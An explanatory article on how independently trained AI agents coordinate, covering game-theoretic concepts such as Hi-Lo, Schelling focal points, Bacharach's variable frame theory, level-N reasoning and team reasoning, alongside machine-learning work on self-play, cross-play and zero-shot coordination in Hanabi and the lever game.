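# Coordination and shared frames among independently trained AI agents

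## The problem: agents trained apart, one task together

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program that drives a car or writes and runs code. Developers usually train an agent on its own or alongside copies of itself. Once in use, it may have to work with agents that other developers trained separately, and agents that are each good at a task may still work badly together. Since the 1950s, researchers in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, have studied how people who cannot talk to each other manage to make matching choices. The question came up again in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, when researchers found that agents that played very well with their training partners could fail almost completely with unfamiliar ones.

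Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve each developed their self-driving cars independently, and that these cars must now deal with one another on the road. When two of them meet where only one can pass, either may go first, as long as both act on the same order. If both wait, traffic stops, and if both go, they collide. This can happen even when both cars drive well. Hayler and colleagues note that this kind of tie-breaking has already been a problem for Waymo's cars. They see the same difficulty in software, where coding tools assign agents built on different companies' language models to the same program.

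### Coordination games and Hi-Lo

In a coordination game, players do well only if their choices fit together. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works as long as everyone picks the same one. Game theorists describe the candidate solutions as Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone driving on the left is one Nash equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another.

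If there is a single rational way to play a game, it has to be a Nash equilibrium. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, take the argument from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If reason singled out one combination of choices, two players who each knew the other was rational could foresee each other's choices. A player whose choice was not a best reply would then switch, so each choice must be a best reply to the other. The argument rules out combinations that are not equilibria, but it doesn't help players choose when a game has several equilibria.

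Hi-Lo is the smallest game that shows this gap. Two players each choose Hi or Lo without communicating. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost anybody can see what to do here, and Gold and Colman report that virtually all players choose Hi in experiments. But it is hard to say why with only the tools of individual choice. A player who reasons by best replies should match the other player's choice, so she needs a forecast of it. The forecast need not be confident, since Hi is the better bet for her whenever the probability that he chooses Hi is above one third. But his choice depends in turn on his forecast of hers. Gold and Sugden (2007) observe in *Theories of Team Agency* that an expectation of Hi is self-fulfilling once both players hold it, and that the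 same is true of an expectation of Lo. Neither player's reasoning uses the premise that (Hi, Hi) is better for both players than (Lo, Lo). Both players can be perfectly rational, know this about each other, know that the other knows it, and so on, and still have no argument that concludes "choose Hi".

Gold and Colman reject the argument that a player who has no idea what her partner will do should give Hi and Lo even odds, and therefore choose Hi because it yields 1 on average and Lo only ½. If this argument were sound, her partner could follow it too and would choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the even odds it assumes. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They admitted that the rule was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

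Theories that assume imperfect reasoning can more easily explain why players choose Hi. A player who wrongly assumes that her partner is equally likely to choose either option will choose Hi, and so will anyone who expects to meet such a player. Gold and Sugden accept this but find it odd that explaining the choice in such a transparent game should require assuming that the players' reasoning is limited. They favour team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do and then does her part.

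### Focal points

Unlike Hi-Lo, many coordination problems have no better match, yet people still coordinate. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling, then teaching at Yale, sent people a questionnaire in which two strangers had to meet in New York City but could not agree on a place beforehand. Any place would do if both went there. A large share of the students chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out, so that players who cannot talk expect each other to choose it.

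Grand Central has no special merit as a place to meet. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview by Steelman (2005) half a century later, Schelling said his students chose it because of their social lives. Most men and women in New England attended separate colleges, couples met in New York, and the trains all came in at Grand Central. He added that later students almost never give that answer. The station and its information desk are still there, so the change was in the background students brought to the question.

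Some focal points depend less on local custom. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a puzzle in which two commanders who cannot communicate must each choose a line on the same map for their troops to occupy, and will clash unless the lines coincide. The line along the river was chosen by 14 of the 22 people who played one commander and 14 of the 23 who played the other. A road would make as good a boundary as a river, but the map had several roads and only one river, so "along the road" would not identify a single line. Schelling thought the rhetorical question "If not here, where?" was the best defence of a focal point.

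The fact that an option stands out may explain why people choose it without giving them a reason to choose it. Gold and Colman make this argument, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A player has reason to choose a conspicuous option only if she expects the other player to choose it because it is conspicuous, and he has reason to do so only if he expects the same of her. People get past this circularity in practice, but an artificial agent will do so only if something in its design or training leads it to the same option as its partner.

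### Self-play and cross-play

Machine-learning researchers usually model a shared task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent sees only part of the situation and all the agents receive the same reward. Each agent acts according to a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. The standard way to obtain a policy is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. Self-play works well for two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, where surprising an opponent with an unusual style is an advantage, but in a cooperative task an unusual style may confuse the partner.

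To see whether a policy works with outsiders, researchers break up the training pairs and recombine them. They call this cross-play. Let J stand for the average total reward that a pair of policies earns, and let A₁ be agent A's policy when it acts as player 1. The self-play score of A is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play score of A and B averages the two ways of seating them:

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

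Agents that score high in self-play but low in cross-play know how to do the task and do it in incompatible ways. Each pair has settled on its own conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all the agents follow it.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) gave the name zero-shot coordination to the problem of getting separately built agents to work well together the first time they meet. The agents' designers may agree beforehand on a general method of training, but they do not know which tasks the agents will face and cannot agree on how to act in them. The agents then meet with fixed policies and no chance to study each other, whereas in ad hoc teamwork an agent learns about its new teammates as they work together.

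Hu and colleagues tested separately trained agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other what they hold. The top score is 25. They trained twelve agents with a leading method of the time, varying only the layout of the neural network and the random seed, which determines the chance events in a training run. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

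Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, attribute the collapse to the situations agents meet in training. Partners in self-play adapt to each other, so they practise in the situations their shared habits produce. A new partner with different habits leads play into situations the agent never had to learn to handle.

### The lever game

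Hanabi is so complicated that it can be hard to see what goes wrong, so Hu and colleagues also describe a game with a single move and nothing to remember. Two strangers face the same ten levers and each pulls one. If they pull the same lever, each gets that lever's reward; otherwise they get nothing. Suppose first that every lever has a reward of 1.0. Without prior agreement, the players can only guess, so they match one time in ten and their average reward is 0.1.

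If one lever's payoff drops to 0.9 while the other nine stay at 1.0, there are ten ways to match, all of them Nash equilibria, and nine are better than the tenth. Self-play finds one of those nine, because partners that learn together can settle on any lever and 1.0 is more than 0.9. Which one it finds depends on chance in the training run. Two agents trained separately therefore match with probability 1/9, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. This is an average over pairs, since one pair in nine always succeeds and the other eight always get nothing. When Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with 30 random seeds, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

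Two agents that both pulled the 0.9 lever would get 0.9 every time. Making one lever worse therefore raises the average score two strangers can achieve from 0.1 to 0.9, provided both use the difference to choose. Suppose a partner pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the rest at random. The odd lever then yields 0.9q on average and any particular 1.0 lever yields (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is the better choice once q exceeds about 11 per cent. But self-play that succeeds in maximising the team's score will never settle on the odd lever, because training partners score more by agreeing on any of the others. Hu and colleagues devised a learning rule that does lead agents to it.

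### What a frame is

Both agents can pull the odd lever, but an agent can choose it as "the odd lever" only if it describes the levers in a way that sets that one apart. The economist Michael Bacharach used the word *frame* for the set of concepts an agent uses to describe its situation and options. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) starts from the principle that a player can choose an object only if she has some way of fixing it in her mind. Its example is a row of wine bottles, one with the slender shape of a hock bottle and the rest with the shape of a claret bottle. A player who notices the shapes can choose the hock bottle, pick a claret bottle at random, or pick any bottle at random, while a player who sees only bottles has just the last option.

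The levers work the same way. An agent that sees no difference between the ten levers can only pick one at random. An agent that groups them by payoff has two more options. The table gives each player's expected payoff for every pairing of the three options.

| | Pull the odd lever | Pick a 1.0 lever | Pick any lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pull the odd lever** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| **Pick a 1.0 lever** | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
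| **Pick any lever** | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.099 |

Without the last row and column, the game is Hi-Lo with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.11 instead of 2 and 1. The frame turns a guess among equally good options into a game where one match is clearly better.

The last column also shows the payoff from using a concept the partner lacks. Against a partner that picks blindly, the odd lever earns 0.09 and a 1.0 lever earns 0.10, so the agent with the richer frame gains nothing by pulling the odd one. Numbering the levers from 1 to 10 lets an agent tell them apart but doesn't help it coordinate, because a stranger may number them in a different order. Unlike the players in Schelling's questions, who shared names and customs before they started, the agents in the lever game have only the payoffs as common ground, because Hu and colleagues leave out all such labels.

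Two agents may both plan to choose the odd one out and still choose different objects. *The Doors of Perception* (Charness and Sontuoso, 2023) gives the example of a cyan triangle, a cyan diamond and a lavender triangle. A player thinking about colour takes the lavender triangle, and a player thinking about shape takes the diamond. In the paper's experiment, people had to match a partner's choice among three such objects. Before each choice, Charness and Sontuoso asked some of them how likely it was that others had noticed the colours, the shapes and the order of the objects. The questions favoured no object over another, yet coordination rates fell, because some participants were now thinking about features their partners had overlooked.

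## How a frame decides which game is played

An agent has more options if it notices which lever pays 0.9. In the 1990s Michael Bacharach built a general account of coordination, called variable frame theory, on this observation. In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) argue that people play a game rationally, but which game they play depends on things that have little to do with reason, such as what they happen to perceive. A player who notices the shapes of the wine bottles and a player who notices only bottles are playing different games, even if they are looking at the same row.

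### From attributes to options

The theory starts with a set of objects and a list of attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute sorts the objects into classes. In an example that Bacharach and Stahl use, the objects are a red cube, a red ball, a blue ball and a yellow ball. Shape gives two classes, the cube and the balls. Colour and shape together separate all four objects. A player's frame consists of the attributes she is thinking about when she chooses. Someone who could tell a cube from a ball if asked, but who isn't thinking about shape, doesn't have shape in her frame.

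Each class of objects gives a player one option. If the class has one object, she can take it. If it has several, she can't single one out, so she can only pick one at random, with equal probability. She can also ignore an attribute she has noticed. A player who thinks only about shape therefore has three options: "take the cube", "take any ball" and "take anything". She can get the blue ball only by chance.

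Her best choice depends on which attributes her partner has noticed, and she may be unsure about that. Bacharach assumed that she can wonder whether her partner has noticed an attribute only if she has noticed it herself, because wondering whether he is thinking about shape already involves thinking about shape. Someone who overlooks an attribute therefore makes no allowance for partners who have noticed it. For the attributes she does notice, Bacharach assumed that she accurately estimates how many other people notice them.

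From here on, the theory uses ordinary game theory. A strategy assigns an option to each frame a player might have. Two players who follow the same strategy are in equilibrium if neither could do better by departing from it, whichever frame she has. Suppose two players choose among ten bottles, one hock-shaped and nine claret-shaped, and both notice the shapes. There are three equilibria in which each player settles on one option. The players always match if both take the hock bottle, match one time in nine if both pick a claret bottle at random, and match one time in ten if both pick any bottle at random.

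### Two principles for choosing among equilibria

Bacharach added two principles for choosing among several equilibria. One of them, payoff dominance, rules out an equilibrium if another is better for both players. In the example above, it leaves only the hock bottle. Harsanyi and Selten adopted the same rule as a stopgap, and Bacharach's theory requires it for the same reason. As with the levers, players who notice the difference then face a Hi-Lo game, and the frame alone doesn't explain why they choose Hi.

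Payoff dominance does not help when several equilibria are equally good. Suppose each of the ten bottles also has its own colour. The players would then be certain to match if they both chose the green bottle, or both chose the bottle of any other colour. Bacharach's second principle, symmetry disqualification, covers this case. If a way of sorting the objects produces two classes of the same size, the players have no reason to expect one rather than the other, so no solution may favour either. Sorting by colour gives ten classes of one bottle each, which rules out all ten colours. Sorting by shape gives a class of one and a class of nine, so the players can still pick out the hock bottle by its shape, but not by its colour.

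A finer description can therefore be less useful than a coarse one. Bacharach and Stahl imagine a row in which one bottle is reddish and the others are different shades of green. A player who sorts the bottles into reddish and greenish can take the reddish one, but if she treats every shade as a separate colour, every bottle is unique and colour gives her no reason to choose one over another.

Symmetry disqualification also limits what the theory can explain. Janssen's survey *Focal Points* (1997) discusses an argument the philosopher David Gauthier made in 1975. Two people want to meet in London, at either Marylebone or St Pancras station. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from Leicester go to St Pancras. Gauthier gave each player two options, to go to the station that stands out or to ignore the difference and pick at random. If those are the only options, both should go to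 St Pancras. Margaret Gilbert objected that anyone who can think of the station that stands out can also think of the one that doesn't. With that third option, there are again two equally good ways to meet.

In variable frame theory, any attribute that separates two objects puts one in each class. The classes are the same size, so the players can only pick at random. Yet when Schelling asked people to match on heads or tails, most chose heads, so something other than rarity must make heads stand out.

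Later theorists made symmetry central to the definition of a frame. *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) describes the information in a frame as a symmetry structure, a record of which options are interchangeable. Machine-learning researchers use a related idea to train agents that ignore arbitrary labels.

### Rarity against availability

A rare attribute doesn't help a player coordinate if her partner hasn't thought of it. Bacharach called the probability that an attribute comes to a player's mind its availability. Janssen illustrates it with ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red. Everyone sees the colours. One red block has a wavy grain and the other nine blocks have a straight one, and a player notices the difference in grain with probability v. Two players match half the time if both pick a yellow block and always if both pick the wavy one, but a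 player who picks the wavy block gets nothing if her partner has missed the grain. A player who notices the grain should therefore pick the wavy block if v is above ½ and a yellow one if v is below ½.

The following variant, with its arithmetic, is an original illustration and does not come from the literature. Suppose three of the ten blocks are red and seven are blue, and one of the blue blocks has the wavy grain. Both players see the colours, and each notices the grain with probability v, independently of the other. A player who misses the grain should pick a red block, since three is fewer than seven. A player who notices it has two rules to compare:

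- If everyone who notices the grain takes the wavy block, she matches whenever her partner has noticed it too, which has probability v. If he hasn't, he picks a red block and they miss each other.
- If everyone picks a red block whatever they have noticed, she matches with probability 1/3.

She does better under the first rule if v is above 1/3, but best replies alone do not settle which rule she should follow. If she expects partners who notice the grain to pick red, she should pick red however large v is. If she expects them to take the wavy block, picking red gives her (1 − v)/3, so she should take the wavy block as soon as v is above 1/4. Both rules are therefore equilibria whenever v is above 1/4, and payoff dominance is needed to select the one that gives a noticing player the higher expected payoff.

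Now suppose a designer writes one rule for both players before either has looked at the blocks. If the rule tells players to take the wavy block when they notice it, they match for certain when both notice it, which has probability v². When neither does, which has probability (1 − v)², they match one time in three. When only one notices it, they never match. The designer therefore compares

v² + (1 − v)²/3 with 1/3.

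Multiplying both sides by three and simplifying gives 4v² > 2v, so picking the wavy block is the better rule only if v is above 1/2. The table shows the chance of a match under that rule, first for each kind of player and then on average. If everyone picks red instead, the chance is always 0.33.

| Probability v of noticing the grain | Player who notices it | Player who misses it | Average over both |
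|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

The two thresholds differ because the player already knows that she has noticed the grain, while the designer doesn't know who will. At v = 0.4, a player who notices the grain raises her chance of matching her partner from 0.33 to 0.40 by taking the wavy block. But the same rule lowers the chance of a player who misses the grain from 0.33 to 0.20, since her partner may take a block she doesn't know is special. Players miss the grain 60 per cent of the time, so the loss outweighs the gain. The player in the theory ignores this loss because she has already noticed the grain when she reasons about it. Bacharach and Stahl apply payoff dominance from the standpoint of a player who notices every attribute, which gives a threshold of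 1/3 in this example.

So between 1/3 and 1/2, players who follow the theory's recommendation match less often than players who ignore the grain. More generally, if the rarest class that everyone sees has m objects, the player's threshold is 1/m and the designer's is 2/(m + 1). These are 1/3 and 1/2 for the three red blocks, and 1/2 and 2/3 for Janssen's two yellow blocks.

The assumption that the players notice things independently also matters. Two agents trained on similar data might tend to notice the same things. Let c be the probability that the partner has noticed the grain, given that the player has. The player compares c with 1/3 and the designer compares c with 1/2, and neither comparison depends on v. An attribute that few agents notice can still be a good basis for a rule if the ones that notice it tend to meet each other.

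### Testing the trade-off with people

Bacharach and the economist Michele Bernasconi tested the theory in an experiment on matching games. The results confirmed most of the theory's claims about these games, including one that Bacharach and Bernasconi call the trade-off theorem. According to this theorem, players who can hope to match only by picking at random from some class of objects will accept a less rare class if it is more likely to be in their partner's frame, and a class less likely to be in that frame if it is rarer.

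Availability is hard to measure, which makes the theory hard to test. Janssen points out that a researcher who infers it from people's choices can make the theory fit nearly anything. If someone takes the wavy block, the researcher can say they thought its grain was easy to notice, and if they take a yellow one, that they thought the grain was hard to notice. Bacharach and Bernasconi instead estimated availability from earlier experiments with the same people and from what those people wrote. Janssen judged that the theory and this way of measuring availability, tested together, did quite well, though a poor fit could have come from a flaw in either.

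They also found that people who had thought of a way to classify the objects overestimated how many others would think of it, which Bacharach and Stahl call noticer bias. In the example with three red blocks, suppose 30 per cent of people notice the grain, but believe that 45 per cent do. Those who notice will take the wavy block when they would do better to pick a red one. Bacharach and Stahl read the 1997 results as giving considerable support to the general approach and mixed support to its assumptions about rationality.

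Charness and Sontuoso took a more direct approach in their experiment with coloured shapes by asking people what they thought others had noticed. The 108 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each played ten matching games. They were randomly paired anew for each game and did not learn any results between games. Each partner earned $1.25 for a match. In every game, a computer took three objects from a set of six and placed them one by one in a column. The objects came in three colours and three shapes.

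Half the participants, the baseline group, guessed what others would choose and then made their own choice. The other half first used three sliders to rate how likely others were to have noticed the objects' colours, shapes and order. Each of them played with a partner from the baseline group and knew that this partner would not see the slider questions.

The questions gave no new information about the objects, which were in plain view. Charness and Sontuoso compare them to asking someone who is about to go for a walk whether it might rain. Someone who has already decided that it won't rain will ignore the question, but someone who hadn't considered rain may look at the clouds and fetch an umbrella. Similarly, asking about shapes should affect only people who hadn't been thinking about shapes. Standard game-theoretic models assume that players are aware of every possibility, so they predict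 no effect.

The answers averaged 87 per cent for colour, 83 per cent for shape and 71 per cent for order. The more confident participants were that others had noticed the colours, the more often they chose the object with the odd colour, and the same held for shape. Participants who were more confident that others had noticed the order were somewhat more likely to choose the top object, though this result was weaker. The experiment supported this part of variable frame theory best, since it shows people weighing an attribute by the chance that their partner has it in mind.

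Having to think about all three attributes also changed people's choices. Participants who had answered the questions chose the top object 50 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent in the baseline group. When one object had an odd colour and another an odd shape, they chose the odd colour less often. Charness and Sontuoso calculated that two people from the baseline group would match 50.2 per cent of the time, and a baseline participant paired with someone who had answered the questions 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random picks. The difference between the two pairings is modest, but it went the same way in all six sessions. Both figures are expected rates based on people's choices, since no two baseline participants played each other and the number of actual matches in a sample this small depends heavily on who met whom.

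Other results went against Bacharach's assumption that an attribute's availability is a constant which everyone who notices the attribute estimates correctly. The slider answers varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of 13 points for colour, 16 for shape and 19 for order, and they shifted from game to game as the objects changed. This is strong evidence that people don't share one correct estimate, but weaker evidence that availability itself varies, because the sliders recorded people's beliefs about others rather than what those others had noticed.

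Charness and Sontuoso's own theory requires less of the players. A player needs only an opinion about how many people notice colour, and need not know the true number. She expects anybody who notices an attribute to favour the object that is odd in that respect, and she chooses the odd object whose attribute she thinks her partner is most likely to have noticed. The theory does not use payoff dominance or symmetry disqualification, but it assumes that odd objects attract people, which Bacharach had tried to derive.

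In Charness and Sontuoso's 2019 version of the study, some participants and their partners saw the same labels on the objects, marking either colour, shape or order. Drawing both players' attention to the same attribute in this way made matches more common. This result is less secure than the main ones because the instructions may have been ambiguous, and the two economists revised them before running the experiment again. It is still consistent with the results from the slider questions, where privately drawing one player's attention to more attributes made matches rarer.

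### Doing without the two principles

Bacharach came to doubt his two principles, payoff dominance and symmetry disqualification. He and Stahl concede that the theory relies heavily on them to pick out one solution and that experiments don't support them well. Payoff dominance seems reasonable when players' interests coincide entirely. But when interests partly conflict, people often prefer the equilibrium that is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do, even if another equilibrium would give both players higher payoffs. Symmetry disqualification is plausible, but by 1997 experiments had not given it serious support in hard cases. Both are also principles of perfect rationality, which Bacharach and Stahl thought too strong for a theory of what people do.

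Janssen criticizes how Bacharach first used payoff dominance. If several equilibria tie for best, it is unclear how players who decide separately could count on reaching any one of them. Janssen accepts the principle only where a single equilibrium is best for everybody. One argument he gives for this version is that players should think of themselves as members of a team and look for the rule that is best if both follow it, which amounts to adopting a we-frame.

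Bacharach and Stahl replaced the two principles with an idea from Stahl's earlier work with Paul Wilson, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about her partner. A level-1 player assumes that her partner is at level 0 and makes the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that her partner is at level 0 or level 1. In the original version, level-0 players choose among the objects at random, with equal probability. If they do that with the wine bottles, players at the higher levels have no reason to choose one bottle over another.

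In the new version, level-0 players choose at random among the classes in their frame, then among the objects within the class. A level-0 player who sorts the ten bottles by shape takes the hock bottle half the time, because it makes up one of her two classes. If she tells every bottle apart by its small flaws, she takes each of them one time in ten. If only a fifth of level-0 players sort purely by shape and the rest tell every bottle apart, they choose the hock bottle 18 per cent of the time, against about 9 per cent for each claret bottle. A level-1 player who notices the shapes sees that the hock bottle gives her the best chance of a match, and level-2 players have even more reason to choose it, so a slight, unthinking tendency among some players becomes a strong one among players who reason about it.

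The same arithmetic applies when the bottles have ten different colours. Telling bottles apart by colour has the same effect as telling them apart by their flaws, so the hock bottle still comes out ahead without symmetry disqualification. Bacharach and Stahl conclude that how players classify the objects does more to explain focal points than any assumption about how rational the players are.

The two theories can disagree. Bacharach and Stahl describe a row of bottles in which a match on the hock bottle pays less than a match on a claret bottle. Suppose there is one hock bottle, which pays 0.51, and two claret bottles, which pay 1 each. Variable frame theory recommends the hock bottle, because a certain 0.51 is better than an even chance of 1. A level-1 player who can also tell the claret bottles apart has to allow for level-0 partners who choose among all three bottles at random. She picks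 a claret bottle unless she thinks at least 97 per cent of level-0 players sort purely by shape or payoff.

Hu and colleagues' lever game has the same structure, with ten objects and a payoff of 0.9 for the odd one. With those numbers, Bacharach and Stahl's formula gives a very different threshold, and a level-1 player should pull the odd lever if she thinks that just 2.5 per cent of level-0 players sort the levers purely by payoff. Both theories recommend the odd lever unless she thinks almost nobody groups the levers that way. When only two objects share the higher payoff and the odd one pays little more than half as much, the recommendation depends heavily on which theory is right.

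Experiments have not settled whether people coordinate by reasoning in levels. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared reasoning in levels with team reasoning in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported reasoning in levels. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games to separate team reasoning from a simpler account, in which each player best responds to a partner who chooses completely at random. The results did not fit the simpler account. They are only partial evidence against Bacharach and Stahl's theory, because its level-0 players choose at random among classes of objects and so already favour the odd one out.

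## Team reasoning: asking what we should do

A Hi-Lo player who reasons by best replies can conclude only that she should choose Hi if she expects her partner to choose it. Team reasoning removes this condition. The player asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of choices is best for the group, and does her part in it. Philosophers proposed forms of the idea from the 1960s on. Gold's *Team Reasoning* traces the present theory to Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden, who developed it separately.

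### The argument, premise by premise

Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as a list of premises and a conclusion. A player *identifies* with a group if she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. The group's payoff function, U, gives each outcome a number according to how well it serves that objective. A fact is common knowledge if every member knows it, every member knows that the others know it, and so on without end. For one member of a group S, the argument runs:

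1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.
5. Therefore, I should do my part in A.

In Hi-Lo the two players always get the same payoff, so U can be that payoff, which is highest at (Hi, Hi). If both players identify with the pair, and this is common knowledge, each concludes that she should choose Hi. Premise 4 is supported by the fact that (Hi, Hi) is better for both players than (Lo, Lo), which best-reply reasoning does not use. Neither player has to predict the other's choice before making her own.

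If S has only one member, the five lines describe ordinary individual reasoning, so team reasoning extends standard game theory without replacing it. The derivation of Hi depends mainly on premise 2, the assumption that both players see the problem as "ours", and does not explain how they came to see it that way.

### Why shared payoffs are not enough

Players who care about each other may still need a special kind of reasoning. Gold and Colman suppose that each player gives weight λ to her own payoff and 1 − λ to her partner's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so the weighted total is the same whatever λ is, and two perfect altruists face the same game as two egoists. Likewise, reinforcement-learning agents that all receive one shared reward have the same goal, but they can't know from that alone which of several ways to reach it.

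The Prisoner's Dilemma makes the difference easier to see. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs below are Gold and Sugden's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

Suppose both players want the highest average payoff for the pair instead of the highest payoff for themselves. Mutual cooperation is then worth 8 to each of them, mutual defection 6, and the mixed outcomes 5. Mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, since a player who expects defection lowers the average from 6 to 5 by cooperating. The game has become a version of Hi-Lo, and individual reasoning still doesn't tell the players which equilibrium to choose. Team reasoners see that mutual cooperation gives the pair more than any other combination,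 and each does her part.

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this kind of argument "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if the payoffs capture everything the players want, a rational player must defect, and anyone who cooperates was really playing a game with different payoffs. Gold and Sugden answer that the payoffs capture what each player wants when she sees herself as a separate agent, and that she may want something else as a member of the pair. So the two sides disagree about whether a person has one set of payoffs or one for each group she might act in. Experiments can't settle that question, although typically 40 to 50 per cent of players cooperate in anonymous, unrepeated Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money.

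### Bacharach's version: allowing for partners who think as "I"

Premise 2 is a strong assumption when the players are strangers. Bacharach therefore worked out what a team reasoner should do when her partner may not be one, and called the result circumspect team reasoning. A player in the we-frame sees a problem for "us" and reasons as a member of the team, while a player in the I-frame sees a problem for "me" and looks for her own best reply. In Bacharach's theory, a player doesn't choose whether the we-frame comes to mind, but he thought some payoffs encourage it. In both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both than another outcome, and noticing this should make them think as "we". But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may also notice that her partner could gain by double-crossing her, which should make her less likely to think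 as "we".

The we-frame occurs to each player with probability ω, independently of the other player. This probability plays the same role for the concept "we" as availability does for colour or grain. Bacharach's followers similarly assume that players who think as "we" correctly judge how many others do.

Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, gives the value of ω above which a team reasoner should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let the group's payoff be 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, and u_F if only one does, where u_F is negative. Players in the I-frame always defect. Suppose that players in the we-frame cooperate. Then:

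- both players are in the we-frame with probability ω², and the group gets 1;
- exactly one is with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and the group gets u_F;
- neither is with probability (1 − ω)², and the group gets 0.

If players in the we-frame defect as well, the group always gets 0. Cooperating is therefore the better rule if

ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)u_F > 0.

Dividing by ω gives ω + 2(1 − ω)u_F > 0, which rearranges to ω(1 − 2u_F) > −2u_F. The threshold is

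ω* = 2u_F / (2u_F − 1).

A rule under which only one of the two players should cooperate yields ωu_F, which is negative and therefore worse than mutual defection. If u_F = −1, a lone cooperator lowers the group's payoff by as much as mutual cooperation raises it, and the threshold for ω is 2/3. At that value, both players cooperate in four pairs out of nine and only one cooperates in another four, so the gains and losses cancel.

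| Group payoff when only one cooperates (u_F) | Threshold ω* |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1/3 |
| −0.5 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 2/3 |
| −2 | 4/5 |
| −5 | 10/11 |

Gold and Sugden's payoffs give group averages of 8, 6 and 5, which rescale to 1, 0 and −0.5. With these values, a team reasoner should cooperate if more than half of all players think as "we".

Bacharach offered this model to explain why some people cooperate and others defect in the same experiment: the cooperators are the players in the we-frame. This explanation works only if cooperating alone doesn't hurt the group too much. If 45 per cent of players cooperate because ω is 0.45, the formula requires u_F to be at least about −0.41. In the game in the table, u_F is lower than that, so these players should have concluded that defecting was better for the group.

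Gold's formula averages over all pairs, including those in which the player herself is in the I-frame. But a player who is already thinking as "we" knows which frame she is in. She expects the group to get 1 with probability ω and u_F with probability 1 − ω, so she expects cooperating to help the group once ω is above u_F/(u_F − 1), or 1/2 when u_F = −1. (This threshold is an original calculation, not Gold's.) When ω is between 1/2 and 2/3, each team reasoner expects the rule "cooperate" to help the group, while a designer who writes the rule for everybody expects it to do harm. Player and designer disagreed in the same way in the example of the wavy-grained block.

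When u_F is above zero, no threshold exists. In the best-known version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the group's payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs, a lone cooperator raises it from 2 to 5. Gold and Colman point out that a team reasoner will then cooperate even if she is certain that her partner will defect. Bacharach accepted such results, and thought that group identification might explain why members of nationalist movements sacrifice their lives.

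A team reasoner who is certain that her partner is not on the team can still choose what is best for the group, given what he will do. If he always chooses Lo in Hi-Lo, she should choose Lo. This case matters for AI agents because one agent's policy may have settled long before it meets the other.

### Sugden's version: acting only with assurance

Sugden rejects the idea that a team reasoner should cooperate without good grounds for thinking that the others will. In his version, mutually assured team reasoning, a player does her part in the best combination only if:

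- she identifies with the group and accepts U as its objective;
- she has reason to believe that the other members do too;
- she has reason to believe that the other members endorse mutually assured team reasoning and act on it;
- everyone in the group has reason to believe that this combination uniquely maximises U.

A person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from what she already accepts, using rules of inference she accepts. As with common knowledge, these beliefs are layered, so she also needs reason to believe that the others have reason to believe the same of her, and so on.

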